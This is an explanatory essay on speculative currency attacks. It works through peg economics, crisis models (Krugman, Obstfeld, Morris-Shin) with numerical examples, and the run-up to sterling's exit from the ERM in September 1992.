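# Speculative attacks and crisis policy: designing interventions that traders will anticipate, and what this teaches about AI shocks

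## How financial crises differ from passive hazards and from attacks by an enemy

Many governments have adopted a currency peg, a promise to hold their currency at a stated price against another, such as the dollar, or within a band around that price. When too many people want to sell the currency, the central bank keeps the peg by buying the currency with its foreign currency reserves. A speculative attack is mass selling by traders who expect this support to end. In financial crises of this kind, which include runs on banks and bond markets, the people who create the danger also watch the authorities and guess what they will do next. Authorities usually respond to a run with a backstop, a promise to lend or buy if private lenders or buyers withdraw.

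### A small bet against the pound

Suppose the Bank of England holds the pound at $2.00. A trader borrows £1 million for a month and immediately sells it for $2 million. This is called short selling, which means selling a borrowed asset in the hope of buying it back later at a lower price. The trade costs $20,000, which covers dealing costs and the interest on the borrowed pounds, minus what the dollars earn. If the peg breaks and the pound falls to $1.70, the trader buys £1 million for $1.7 million, repays the loan and keeps $280,000 after costs. If the peg holds, the trader buys the pounds back at $2.00 and loses $20,000.

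At those prices the bet is worth making whenever the chance of a devaluation is better than one in fifteen. A trader who thinks the peg has a 90% chance of surviving still expects to make $10,000. The peg makes the bet this lopsided. A floating currency can rise as easily as it can fall, and a rise can cost a short seller a lot of money. When traders doubt a peg, the currency is usually already near the bottom of its band, and the top of the band limits how far it can recover.

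*Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) models the same bet by setting the gross gain from a successful attack at 1 and the cost of short selling at *t*. The trader gains 1 − *t* if the peg falls and loses *t* if it holds, and so attacks when the probability of success is at least *t*. In the example, *t* is one fifteenth. A central bank can raise *t* by raising interest rates, but this also makes borrowing more expensive for everyone else who borrows in the currency.

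The central bank's other defence is to keep buying its own currency. In *Capital Flows, Hedge Funds and Market Failure*, Yam (1999), then head of Hong Kong's monetary authority, points out that a central bank resisting a rise in its currency can in theory supply as much of it as buyers want, but one resisting a fall can spend only the reserves it has. Attackers still fail sometimes. Naef (2022) recounts in *Britain's Last Currency Crisis* that Britain sold over $22 billion of reserves in a few hours in September 1992 and lost its peg, while France kept its peg that month and made a profit.

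### Four questions about a hazard

Governments also prepare for floods and wars, but the methods they use for either are partly unsuited to financial crises. This section uses four questions to identify where those methods fail.

| | Flood | Currency market | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it respond to expected policy? | No | Yes: traders sell before a devaluation they expect | Yes: it looks for the weak point in the defence |
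| Does it gain when the defence fails? | No | Yes, for those who have sold short | Yes |
| Does it want the failure for its own sake? | No | No: the failure is a way to make money | Yes |
| Will it stop when the price is wrong? | No: price has no bearing on it | Usually, and it may reverse | Not reliably: it will bear losses to win |

A flood is a passive hazard, a danger whose course does not depend on what anyone expects the authorities to do. A river's height depends on rain and snowmelt, and engineers can publish the height of a levee without affecting how high the water rises. Flood policy can still change how much there is to lose, because people who trust a levee may build more houses behind it.

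Currency traders are a strategic hazard, meaning a danger created by people who act on their forecasts of policy for gain rather than to cause harm. Once traders know the size of the central bank's reserves, they can estimate how much selling would exhaust the reserves. Most would be just as happy to make the same money by buying pounds. A hostile state is an adversary, meaning that it wants the defender to fail and will accept losses to make that happen.

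Traders differ from an enemy most clearly when an attack stops being profitable. They may then buy back what they sold, whereas an enemy that has suffered losses does not normally start helping its target. The Financial Stability Forum's *Report of the Working Group on Highly Leveraged Institutions* (2000), an inquiry by an international body of financial authorities, examined six economies whose markets came under pressure in 1998. Many of the sellers were hedge funds, lightly regulated investment funds that can borrow heavily and sell short. When Russia suspended payments on its debts that August, several funds lost capital, became less willing to take risks, and closed their short positions within weeks. Malaysia's capital controls led funds to close their bets against the ringgit immediately. Closing a short position requires buying, so the same traders who had pushed these currencies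 down helped to push them up again in September and October.

So an authority facing traders can use measures that would be useless against a river and unreliable against an enemy. It can make betting against the currency more expensive or less likely to pay off, and if it convinces traders that the currency is undervalued, some of them will buy it. But traders take each of these measures into account before the authority uses it.

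### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The fund manager George Soros uses the term "reflexivity" for the loop in which beliefs about a market change the market, which then changes the beliefs. *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle* (Soros 2014) starts from the idea that people think both to understand the world and to change it to their advantage, and that in a market they do both at once. A share's price can therefore affect whether the share is worth that price, while beliefs about the rain have no effect on whether it is raining.

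Soros's example is a company that raises its earnings per share by issuing new shares at an inflated price. In an invented case, a company with 100 shares earns $100 a year, or $1 a share, then sells another 100 shares and invests the proceeds at 5%. If investors pay $10 a share, the company raises $1,000 and earns an extra $50, so earnings per share fall to 75 cents. If enthusiastic investors pay $50, it raises $5,000 and earns an extra $250, so earnings per share rise to $1.75. The enthusiasm has produced the growth that seems to justify it, at least for a while. With a peg, the loop runs downwards. Doubt leads to selling, which uses up reserves, and smaller reserves give better grounds for doubt.

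Soros does not claim to have discovered any of this, and credits Keynes, Merton and Popper among others with seeing parts of it earlier. He also concedes that theories of society cannot be expected to yield definite predictions, which limits their use to an official who has to decide within hours whether to go on spending reserves. He asks whether a computerised trading program counts as a "thinking participant", but does not settle the question. The answer matters less for the classification here than for his philosophy, because a program whose orders depend on a forecast of policy can drain reserves as well as a person can.

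Governments in the 1970s compared policies by running them through statistical models fitted to past data. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas objected that the numbers in such a model summarise decisions people made while expecting a particular kind of policy. According to this objection, now called the Lucas critique, a change in policy also changes those decisions, so the fitted numbers no longer apply.

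His worked example is a tax credit for firms that buy machinery. A firm that expects the credit to vanish next year has a strong reason to buy now, since next year's buyers will pay full price and its own machine will hold its value. A firm that expects the credit to last has no such reason to hurry. In Lucas's model, switching the credit on raises the stock of machinery that firms want by an amount proportional to

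1 + *r* + (*q* − *p*)(1 − *δ*)

where *r* is the yearly cost of capital, *δ* the share of a machine that wears out each year, *p* the probability that a credit now in force will still be there next year, and *q* the probability that an absent one will be introduced. Lucas took *r* as 0.14 and *δ* as 0.15. The forecasters he was criticising had treated every credit as permanent (*p* = 1, *q* = 0), which gives 0.29. A credit that lasts a year and returns after an average of five (*p* = 0, *q* = 0.2) gives 1.31, about four and a half times as much. Lucas thought the true multiple probably somewhat smaller, because firms do not adjust their investment within a single year, but still large enough to make the standard forecasts useless for a temporary measure.

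A central bank can make the same mistake with a peg. If it carefully measured how fast money leaves the country as reserves fall, but did so while nobody knew at what level of reserves it would give up the peg, its figures will not reliably predict what happens after it publishes that level. Lucas's remedy was to compare announced and well-understood rules, since outside observers can predict how people will respond to a policy only when both groups understand the policy the same way. His advice is harder to follow for crises than for tax policy, because crises are rare and few countries have had several under the same rule.

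Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, concerns the measures themselves. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces the original wording, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The regularity may be genuine, but *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that it depends on the institutions in force when the data were collected. According to the newsletter post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern is the source of the catchier version, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. The post adds that Goodhart advised on the New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have opposed targets in general.

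Banking is a clear case. Value-at-risk is an estimate of the loss that a bank's trading positions should exceed on only a small share of days, one in a hundred in the version that regulators adopted. Daníelsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, gives two reasons why the estimate becomes less reliable once supervisors use it. First, a bank can design its trades to make the reported figure look good, for instance by selling insurance against disasters too rare to show up in it. Second, forecasting risk, unlike forecasting the weather, changes what is being forecast, because banks act on the forecasts. In 1998 volatility for some assets jumped from 16 to 40, and many institutions breached similar limits together and sold the same assets into a falling market. It is uncertain how much of that was due to regulation. Daníelsson notes that regulation played no direct part in the stock market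 crash of 1987, when investors who had voluntarily bought the same automatic selling strategy also sold together as prices fell.

### Are the traders messengers or enemies?

Some economists doubt that traders belong in a separate category between passive hazards and enemies. They argue that when a government has promised an exchange rate its economy cannot sustain, speculators only hasten its collapse and are not to blame for it. A 1998 study by the International Monetary Fund, which Corsetti and colleagues summarise, concluded that hedge funds moved later than other investors in the Asian crisis, though it covered events only up to late 1997. The Financial Stability Forum's working group accepted that the six economies would have faced considerable pressure in 1998 even without such funds in their markets.

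Yam uses Hong Kong's experience to argue the opposite. In Yam's account, the funds first borrowed Hong Kong dollars so that a later rise in interest rates would not hurt them. Then they built up bets against Hong Kong shares. The number of open contracts on the main share index more than doubled in the five months to the end of August 1998, to 103,101, worth US$4.7 billion. Finally, the funds sold Hong Kong dollars heavily to drive up interest rates and so lower share prices. A fund in this position could profit even if the peg survived, which removes most of the small loss in the pound example. Yam was a party to the dispute, and he admits that hard evidence of what the funds did is difficult if not impossible to obtain.

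The Forum's inquiry found support for parts of this. According to official data, three hedge funds at one time held about half of the net open position in Hong Kong's share index futures, and their positions moved together. Bets against some of the six currencies may have reached the value of two to six months of the country's exports. Several members thought that large funds could be an independent source of pressure, but others found the evidence too thin to say so.

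The two camps may be describing different countries. In the model of Corsetti and colleagues, a peg's fundamentals are the underlying conditions that determine how much pressure it can bear. When they are weak enough, the peg falls without any attack, and when they are strong enough, it survives even if every trader sells. In between, the peg falls only if enough traders attack, and the presence of one large trader makes the small ones more willing to sell. This effect can be slight, depending on who is better informed, but it is much larger if the small traders can see the large trader's position before they move. The Forum's members similarly judged, without a formal model, that self-fulfilling attacks are unlikely when fundamentals are strong and more likely when there are some weaknesses and confidence is fragile.

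Better data could settle more of this. The study group behind the Forum's findings lacked dated records of who held which positions, and it could not know what would have happened without the hedge funds. Its choice of cases made the second problem worse, because hedge funds were active in all six economies. A fair test would compare countries with similar debts, reserves and banking troubles, some with large short positions against their currencies and some without. If the pegs failed at the same rate in both groups, that would suggest the traders were reacting to a country's existing weaknesses rather than causing its peg to fail.

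Selling early doesn't show that a fund was trying to push the market down, because the fund may simply be better informed. Trades that make no sense on their own are stronger evidence. Some participants told the study group that funds placed large orders when few others were trading, at lunchtime or between the main sessions, which gets the seller a worse price but moves the market further. As the Financial Stability Forum notes, such a trader may only have been in a hurry. But haste would be an unlikely explanation if the records showed the same fund repeatedly accepting bad prices in the currency market while holding a bet on shares that paid off as a result. Later prices also provide some evidence, since a currency that traders pushed down should recover when they leave, while one they exposed as overvalued should stay down. However, a panic among small sellers would also produce a fall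 followed by a recovery.

Even if all this evidence went against the funds, it would show that they planned and manipulated the market for profit, which would not be enough to make them adversaries. A hostile government could also sell Hong Kong dollars, and at the time its orders would look like anyone else's. It could be distinguished later if it kept selling after all its related bets were losing money. In Yam's account, the funds instead unwound their positions once the government began buying shares against them.

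## Working out when an attack will pay and succeed

Traders attack a peg when they expect to profit. To judge how exposed it is, a central bank has to look at the bet as traders do, including what each trader expects the others to do. Economists have worked on this since the 1970s. Their oldest models predict the date a peg will fail. Later models allow for governments that can choose whether to defend the peg, and for traders who are unsure about each other.

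### Why traders attack before the reserves run out

Suppose a government spends more than it collects in tax, and the central bank covers the gap by lending it newly created money. People who do not want to hold the extra money exchange it for foreign currency at the pegged price, so each new pound costs the central bank about a pound's worth of reserves. Flood and Kramer (1996), in *Economic Models of Speculative Attacks and the Drachma Crisis of May 1994*, point out that the government must eventually give up either this way of funding its deficit or the peg, and usually gives up the peg.

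In *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises*, Krugman (1979) described how reserves fall steadily until traders suddenly buy everything that is left, generally well before the reserves would have run out on their own. Robert Flood and Peter Garber simplified the model in 1984 and worked out when the attack happens.

Their method uses the shadow exchange rate, which is the price foreign currency would have if traders bought the remaining reserves today and the central bank then let its currency float. If that price is below the peg, the attackers lose money because they bought at the peg and must sell for less. If it is above the peg, they make an instant profit, but each trader could make more by buying just before the others, so everyone moves earlier. As Flood and Kramer explain, the attack can therefore happen only at the moment when the shadow rate equals the peg.

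A version in logarithms, close to the one in Drakos's lecture slides *Speculative Attacks*, needs four quantities:

- *s*, the pegged exchange rate, in units of home currency per unit of foreign currency, so that a higher number means a weaker home currency;
- *d*, domestic credit today, which is the part of the money supply that the central bank created by lending at home;
- *μ*, the yearly growth rate of domestic credit;
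- *α*, the percentage by which people cut their holdings of money when the interest rate rises by one point.

Both *s* and *d* are in logarithms. To keep the algebra short, suppose that foreign prices and interest rates never change, and choose units in which they drop out. Home prices then move one for one with the exchange rate, and the home interest rate equals the speed at which people expect the currency to fall. If *m* is the logarithm of the money supply, people's demand for money gives

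*m* − *s* = −*α* × (expected yearly fall in the currency)

While people trust the peg, they expect no fall, and *m* = *s*. After an attack the reserves are gone and only domestic credit is left. It grows at the rate *μ*, so the currency also falls at the rate *μ*, and the shadow rate after *T* years is *d* + *μT* + *αμ*. Setting this equal to *s* gives the date of the attack:

*T* = (*s* − *d*)/*μ* − *α*

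The first term is the time the reserves would last if nobody attacked. In an invented country, the money supply is £100 billion, made up of £60 billion of domestic credit and £40 billion of reserves. Credit grows by 10% a year and *α* is 1. The reserves would last 5.1 years without an attack, but the attack comes after 4.1 years, when £9.5 billion remain. When the peg ends, the interest rate rises by ten percentage points and people want to hold about a tenth less money. The £9.5 billion that traders hand over for the last reserves is the money that people no longer want to hold. Just before the attack, an official who projected the fall in reserves without allowing for one would expect them to last another year.

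The formula describes a crisis whose date everyone can foresee and in which the exchange rate does not jump when the attack comes. Broner (2007) shows that these features depend on everyone being perfectly informed. When people have private information, the attack can come after the date in the formula, and the currency then drops suddenly. So *T* is better read as the earliest date on which an attack could be profitable.

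The model also assumes that the central bank lets the money supply shrink during the attack. In practice, central banks usually replace the lost money by lending to banks or buying domestic bonds, which economists call sterilisation. *Collapsing Exchange Rate Regimes* (Flood, Garber and Kramer, 1995) calls the standard assumption "grossly at odds with actual experience". If the central bank in the example replaced the £9.5 billion, the shadow rate would be weaker than the peg from the start, however large the reserves, and traders should attack on the first day. But many pegs have lasted for years under central banks that sterilise. With the Mexican peso's collapse of December 1994 in mind, Flood, Garber and Kramer therefore built a model in which investors also care which currency their bonds are in.

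### Governments that could defend a peg but may choose not to

In Krugman's model, the central bank keeps lending until it has no reserves left to sell. Maurice Obstfeld, in *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1986), argued that a crisis can also be purely self-fulfilling, so a peg may break even if the country could have kept it forever. His later work emphasised the three ranges of fundamentals from the previous section. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) explains these ranges by comparing the value the government puts on keeping its promise with the cost of defending the peg. That cost is higher when more traders attack and lower when the economy is strong. The government devalues when the cost exceeds the value.

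We can measure fundamentals by the amount of selling, in billions of pounds, that the government will absorb before it prefers to devalue. Call this amount θ, and suppose traders can sell at most £50 billion. The middle range, in which the peg falls only if enough traders attack, then runs from zero to £50 billion. If θ is £30 billion, traders bring about whichever outcome they all expect. If they all expect an attack, they sell £50 billion and the peg falls, but if none of them expects one, nobody sells and the peg holds.

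A country can have large reserves and still have a small θ. Higher interest rates keep money from leaving, but they also raise costs for ordinary borrowers, and traders will doubt a government's commitment to the peg if it has to raise rates during a recession. Lenders who fear a devaluation also demand higher interest in advance, so the fear alone makes the peg more expensive to keep.

Obstfeld's account is more realistic than Krugman's about what governments do, but less useful for prediction. Morris and Shin note that, by most accounts, Europe's pegs were vulnerable for at least two years before the crises of the early 1990s, and Mexico's for perhaps a year before it broke. An official who learns that θ is £30 billion learns that an attack is possible, but not whether it will happen this week or at all. The official also can't tell whether a tax on currency trading would help, because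 the model doesn't explain where traders' expectations come from.

Economists call models like Krugman's "first-generation" and models like Obstfeld's "second-generation". *Perspectives on the Recent Currency Crisis Literature* combines the two in one framework, in which the strength of a government's commitment to the peg is derived within the model. However, Krugman (1999), in *Balance Sheets, the Transfer Problem, and Financial Crises*, thought neither generation could explain the number and nature of the emerging-market crises of 1997 and 1998. Most of the "third-generation" models proposed for these crises centred on banks, but Krugman's own put more weight on companies that had borrowed in foreign currency.

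A company might have factories worth 150 million in local currency and a debt of $100 million, at an exchange rate of one to one. If the dollar rises to 1.5 units of local currency, the debt is worth as much as the factories, and the company can no longer borrow to invest. When this happens to many companies, the economy shrinks, foreign lenders leave and the currency falls further. An official judging a peg would therefore need to know companies' foreign debts as well as the central bank's assets. The attack can also increase the size of the devaluation, on which the traders' profit depends.

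### How small differences in information lead to one threshold

Morris and Shin traced the problem with timing to an assumption about what traders know. In the example with a θ of £30 billion, every trader knows the figure exactly and knows that the others do too. Real traders read the same news and come to slightly different conclusions, so each must guess what the others concluded. Morris and Shin proved that even very small differences leave only one possible outcome for each state of the economy. The peg falls if θ is below an attack threshold, θ*, and survives if θ is above it.

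In a comment printed with *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling* (Morris and Shin, 2001), Andrew Atkeson explains why by imagining a crowd facing riot police. Some people think the police are too weak to stop even a single rioter, so they will riot whatever anyone else does. People who think the police are slightly stronger can count on this group to join in, so they will riot too. That makes rioting safe enough for people with the next higher estimate, and so on. At the other end, people who think the police could contain the whole crowd will stay out. Those with slightly lower estimates know that this group won't help them, so they stay out as well. The two chains of reasoning eventually meet at the threshold.

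The threshold is easy to calculate when traders' estimates are nearly exact. Suppose a trader who sells the currency gains *D* if the peg falls and pays *t* whether or not it falls, both as shares of the amount sold. Selling then pays if the probability of success is at least *t*/*D*, as with the bet against the pound in the previous section.

Consider a trader who is exactly undecided. Traders with lower estimates of θ than hers will sell, and traders with higher estimates will not. She has no idea how her estimate ranks among the others, so as far as she knows the share of traders who will sell is equally likely to be anything from none to all. If traders can sell at most *m*, their total sales are equally likely to be any amount between zero and *m*. The peg falls if sales reach θ*, which has a probability of 1 − θ*/*m*. Since she is undecided, this must equal *t*/*D*:

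1 − θ*/*m* = *t*/*D*, and so θ* = *m*(1 − *t*/*D*)

Morris and Shin's original formula for this case assumed that the undecided trader puts the chance of success at one half. The amount of money available to speculators then dropped out of the formula, and Morris and Shin concluded that capital controls would do little against well-informed traders. Heinemann (2000), in a comment on *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, showed that the chance of success is one minus the share of traders whose sales are needed to break the peg, so the original formula is correct only if that share is exactly one half. His corrected condition reduces to the formula above when the gain is fixed and the share needed is θ*/*m*. In that formula, a control that halves what traders can sell also halves the threshold, however well informed they are.

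### What it costs to move the threshold

In an invented case, traders can sell £50 billion and expect a 10% devaluation. Interest rates are five percentage points a year higher at home than abroad, and the traders expect to hold their positions for a week, which costs them about 0.1%. The threshold is therefore 50 × (1 − 0.1/10), or £49.5 billion, so the peg falls unless the government will absorb almost everything traders could sell.

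To halve the threshold, the central bank has to make the position cost 5% for the week, or about 260% a year. The table shows the threshold for other rates, without compounding.

| Yearly interest cost | Cost for one week | Threshold if traders expect to hold for one week | Threshold if traders expect to hold for four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | £49.5bn | £48.1bn |
| 50% | 1.0% | £45.2bn | £30.8bn |
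| 185% | 3.6% | £32.2bn | No attack pays |
| 260% | 5.0% | £25.0bn | No attack pays |
| 500% | 9.6% | £1.9bn | No attack pays |

How long traders expect to wait matters as much as the interest rate. A rate of 50% hardly discourages someone who expects the peg to fall within days, but it takes away more than a third of the possible profit if the government looks ready to hold out for a month.

Each extra percentage point of cost lowers the threshold by £5 billion when traders expect the currency to fall by 10%, but by only £1.7 billion when they expect it to fall by 30%. In the 1990s several economists proposed small taxes on currency trading to discourage speculation. Morris and Shin thought these taxes would have the most effect when a devaluation would be mild, which is when they were least needed. Heinemann agreed that this is often true but showed that a small cost can also have a large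 effect when a devaluation would be large, if the share of traders needed to break the peg hardly changes with the state of the economy.

In May 1994, Greece successfully defended the drachma with very high interest rates. To control inflation, its central bank had been letting the currency lose value only slowly, though it did not hold a strict peg. Flood and Kramer report that public debt had risen from about 93% to about 120% of national income, and that many in business thought the drachma overvalued. When Greece prepared to lift its last controls on short-term movements of money, traders began to sell. The central bank spent about $1 billion, a quarter of its liquid reserves, in one week. It then raised its overnight penalty rate to 185%, and by the middle of June the drachma had more than recovered against the dollar.

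The case does not fit the older model well. Greece's reserves had generally been rising before the attack, so an official waiting for a steady drain would have had no warning. Flood and Kramer attribute the attack partly to the end of controls, which made it cheap to bet against the drachma, and its failure to the interest rates, which suddenly made such bets expensive. But banks were lending to each other against securities at 40% to 50%, far below the penalty rate. At 50%, a one-week bet on a 10% fall would still have been attractive. Traders may have expected a smaller devaluation or a longer fight, or decided that Greece could absorb more selling than they had thought. We cannot tell which from the interest rates alone.

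Sweden raised interest rates much further than Britain did. On 16 September 1992, the day Britain left Europe's system of pegged exchange rates, the Swedish central bank raised its overnight lending rate to 500%. With the invented amounts in the table, this would lower the threshold to about £2 billion. The krona survived the attack, but it came under pressure again that autumn, and Sweden let it float on 19 November.

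The formula doesn't show why a defence like Sweden's is hard to repeat, because it treats θ, the amount of selling the government will absorb, as fixed while the central bank raises the cost of selling. A very high interest rate also makes the government less willing to keep defending the peg, and Sweden was already in a banking crisis and a deep recession. Each day at such a rate therefore lowers both the threshold and θ, and the peg becomes safer only if the threshold falls faster than θ.

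### What changes when one trader is large

So far each trader has been too small to affect the outcome alone. Corsetti and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, add a large trader. In a simple version of their model, suppose that one fund controls £10 billion of the £50 billion and knows θ exactly. It will sell whenever its sales and those of the small traders would together break the peg.

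Let the cost of the position be half the gain, as it is at 260% for a week. Without the fund, the threshold is £25 billion. With it, the undecided small trader can count on £10 billion of sales in any attack that would succeed with the fund's help. The other small traders' sales are equally likely to be anything from zero to £40 billion, and she needs an even chance that they will supply the rest. She has one if the rest is £20 billion, so the threshold is £30 billion. If *λ* is the fund's share of the money, the general formula is

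θ* = *m*(1 − (1 − *λ*)*t*/*D*)

A government that will absorb £27 billion of sales would survive an attack by small traders with £50 billion between them, but it would lose if one fund held £10 billion of that total. The fund makes the attack more likely to succeed because £10 billion of the selling no longer depends on many separate traders correctly guessing what the others will do.

The fund matters much less when speculation is cheap. At an interest cost of 5%, the threshold is £49.5 billion without the fund and £49.6 billion with it, because nearly everyone would attack anyway. So a central bank has most reason to worry about a large trader when it has made attacks expensive enough to deter small traders. If the small traders can watch the fund sell before they decide, the threshold can rise almost to £50 billion. They know a well-informed fund would not have sold unless it expected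 enough of them to follow.

### When a single threshold is no longer certain

The single threshold depends on traders having good private information compared with what they all know in common. Hélène Rey, the other economist whose comment appears with Morris and Shin's 2001 paper, showed how easily the result can fail. That paper deals with bank runs. The precision of information is one divided by its variance. If *P* is the precision of public information about a bank's investments, and *Q* the precision of each depositor's private information, there is certain to be a single threshold if

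*P*²(*P* + *Q*) / (*Q*(*P* + 2*Q*)) ≤ 2*π*

With *P* = 2 and *Q* = 1, the left side is 3, which is below 2*π*, or about 6.3. If both kinds of information become three times as precise, the left side is 9, and there may again be several possible outcomes. An official would therefore have to know how precise each kind of information is in absolute terms, not just that public information is twice as precise as private information. Rey thought this would be extremely difficult to find out. She also pointed out that if traders play the game more than once, everyone learns about the strength of the defence from the size of the first attack, which turns private information into public information.

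Atkeson objects that traders could learn from market prices whether the peg will survive. Banks and investors buy options that pay out if a currency falls, and the price of these options is public. If θ determines whether the peg will survive, the options should be cheap when it will survive and expensive when it won't. Currency traders check these prices, so each could then ignore their own estimate and do what everyone else was doing. Until someone explains why the prices don't reveal the outcome, the £49.5 billion in the example can't be treated as a forecast. It is more useful for comparing measures, such as a higher interest rate and a limit on how much traders can borrow.

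Historical data do not easily settle whether a particular crisis was avoidable. Gary Gorton studied American bank panics between 1863 and 1914 and concluded that they happened when some indicator of risk passed a critical level. This pattern fits depositors responding to real problems, but it also fits a model by Morris and Shin in which many depositors run only because they expect others to run. The model measures a bank's return on a scale where the doubtful cases lie between 0 and 1. Depositors as a group do best to leave their money in the bank if its return is above 0, but they run whenever it is below about 0.5. Runs on banks with returns between 0 and 0.5 are therefore wasteful, even though these are still the weaker banks.

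In the same model, a bank could prevent nearly all of the wasteful runs by charging a 39% fee on early withdrawals, but this would be expensive for people who urgently needed their money.

Morris and Shin suggest a better test. If depositors care about what others believe, news that everyone has seen should affect withdrawals more than equally important news that few have seen. Rey proposes looking at what happens after a futures market opens and gathers traders' opinions into a single public price.

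### Testing the models on people

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because the experimenter decides what each person knows. In 2004, Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels published an experiment that tested the theory. Groups of 15 people chose repeatedly between a safe payment and an attack that paid only if enough of them joined. In some sessions everyone saw the true state of the imaginary economy, and in others each person saw a slightly different estimate of it.

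Most participants behaved as though they had a personal cutoff for attacking, and when the experimenters changed the payments, the cutoffs moved in the direction the theory predicts. Participants tended to attack more readily than the theory implies, and more readily still when everyone saw the same number. In theory, several outcomes are possible when everyone has the same information, but the results were not much harder to predict in that case.

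In 2020, Michal Szkup and Isabel Trevino reported a larger departure from the theory when they varied how precise each person's information was. Very precise information brought people close to the outcome that was best for the group, rather than to the cautious cutoff that the theory's formula predicts. When asked what they expected others to do, participants with precise information were too optimistic about others joining in, and those with vague information were too pessimistic.

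In a currency crisis, traders as a group do best when they attack together and succeed. If professional traders behave as these participants did, a central bank that relied on the formula would underestimate the danger when traders are well informed about its weaknesses. Professionals may well behave differently, because laboratory participants have little money at stake, have borrowed nothing, and face a fixed rule instead of a government that can change its mind. Experiments are therefore better evidence about how people guess each other's actions than about how much selling a real peg can withstand.

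In its system-wide exploratory scenario, the Bank of England asked each of about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms what it would do in an imagined shock to financial markets. The Bank then worked out how their combined actions would affect markets, and asked the firms how they would respond to those effects. It published the results in November 2024.

The exercise showed that the firms' plans could not all succeed. Some firms expected to raise cash by borrowing more from banks against their government bonds than the banks were willing to lend. A supervisor who examined the firms one at a time could have judged each plan sensible. None of the models above would have shown the mismatch either, because in them every trader is right, on average, about what the others will do.

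A central bank could run a similar exercise for a peg to estimate how much traders could sell and how long they would expect to wait. The answers would be less reliable than those about borrowing, because a hedge fund planning to bet against the pound would have every reason to hide it, while a pension fund has little reason to hide from the Bank of England that it would need cash in a crisis. Even a hedge fund that answered honestly could change its plans as soon as it learned what the others had said.

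## Deciding whether to defend and when to stop: sterling in 1992

On 16 September 1992, known in Britain as Black Wednesday, the Bank of England bought pounds from early morning until mid-afternoon to keep Britain in the Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), but by evening Britain had left. The ERM held European currencies within bands around agreed rates, and in practice the other members followed the Deutschmark. The pound's central rate was DM 2.95 and its floor was DM 2.778. When a currency reached its floor, the rules required central banks to buy it.

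The models in the previous section treat the amount of selling a government will absorb as a single number. In Britain, that amount resulted from a series of decisions, and ministers made most of them without deciding how much they were prepared to lose.

### Joining without preparing for an attack

Treasury officials had foreseen much of the problem seven years earlier. In November 1985, while Nigel Lawson, the chancellor (Britain's finance minister), was trying to persuade Margaret Thatcher to join the ERM, they sent him a paper on how Britain would cope with pressure on the pound. Peter Sedgwick, one of those officials, describes the paper in an article for OMFIF, a think tank on central banking. The officials warned that intervention would be "of very limited use" because the flows Britain had to offset could be vast. Foreigners' sterling holdings in London had grown from $6.2 billion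 in 1973 to $42.4 billion by early 1985. The officials added that interest rates might have to go up "very vigorously indeed".

Lawson called the analysis flawed and doubted that membership would give traders a one-way bet. But his own paper to Thatcher listed some of the same precautions, including an understanding with the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, before entry. Thatcher refused to join in 1985. When Britain did join in October 1990, it had no such understanding and cut interest rates at the same time.

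The missing agreement mattered because German help had always been conditional. The ERM's founding document promised support "unlimited in amount". But *Imported or Home Grown?* (Eichengreen and Naef, 2020) describes letters between the German finance minister and the Bundesbank's president, Otmar Emminger, that let the Bundesbank stop buying a partner's currency if it thought the partner had not adjusted its policies enough.

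Germany ran large deficits to pay for its 1990 reunification, and the Bundesbank raised interest rates to hold down inflation. Britain was in recession and wanted lower rates. It had cut its own from 15% to 10% since joining the Exchange Rate Mechanism, but it could not go much below Germany's without weakening the pound. Raising British rates would have hurt homeowners with mortgages, whom the Conservative government had promised to protect.

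In the spring of 1992 two young officials, Jonathan Portes and Jeremy Heywood, wrote a private paper telling Norman Lamont, by then the chancellor, that Britain had joined the ERM at too high a rate. They suggested devaluing within the ERM, or leaving and rejoining later. Portes recalls in IPPR's *1992 and all that* that Lamont broadly agreed, told them to forget it, and asked for a speech making the best possible case for membership. Portes now thinks a managed devaluation would probably have turned into an unmanaged exit, since nobody knew the right rate. In August Lamont tried and failed to persuade the prime minister, John Major, to suspend membership, according to OMFIF's *Six lessons from Black Wednesday for today's central bankers*.

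### What traders learned before 16 September

On 26 August, when the pound was little more than a pfennig above its floor, Lamont promised to do "whatever is necessary" to keep it in the ERM. A week later the government announced that it would borrow foreign currency worth 10 billion ecus, a unit based on a basket of European currencies, and use it to buy pounds. The Bank of England's *Operation of monetary policy* (1992) records that the pound rose from about DM 2.79 to DM 2.8225, then fell back to DM 2.7860 within a week.

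The loan showed that the government would borrow to defend the peg, but it also increased how much Britain could lose. Italy turned down a large foreign loan that summer because of that risk. Meanwhile, Soros was building a position of about $10 billion against the pound.

European finance ministers met in Bath on 4 and 5 September. Naef recounts from the Bank of England's archives that Lamont repeatedly pressed Helmut Schlesinger, the Bundesbank's president, to cut German interest rates. Schlesinger would say only that he saw no immediate need to raise them. Lamont then told the press that Germany had firmly promised not to raise rates. This reassured investors for a few days, but it left the pound dependent on a promise that Schlesinger had not made and could contradict at any time.

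He did so in private three days later, when Europe's central bank governors met in Basel. The French governor proposed that they reaffirm the commitments made after Bath, and Schlesinger replied that the Bundesbank had not been a party to any agreement. On the fringes of the meeting, Schlesinger spoke to Soros, who came away convinced that the lira and the pound would soon fall. Soros now knew more about German support than anyone relying on Lamont's statement, which made him an example of the previous section's large trader who knows more than the small ones about how strong the defence is.

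On Saturday 12 September the German finance ministry and the Bundesbank agreed to stop supporting the lira, as the Emminger letters allowed, and Italy devalued it by 7%. According to the hosts of a finance podcast, in The Blindspot's *ALTIF Transcripts*, Germany offered to lower its rates if Italy and Britain devalued, but Major refused. On the Monday the Bundesbank cut one of its rates by half a percentage point and another by a quarter, less than traders had hoped. That day the Bank of England's dealers wrote that the market saw the pound as the next candidate.

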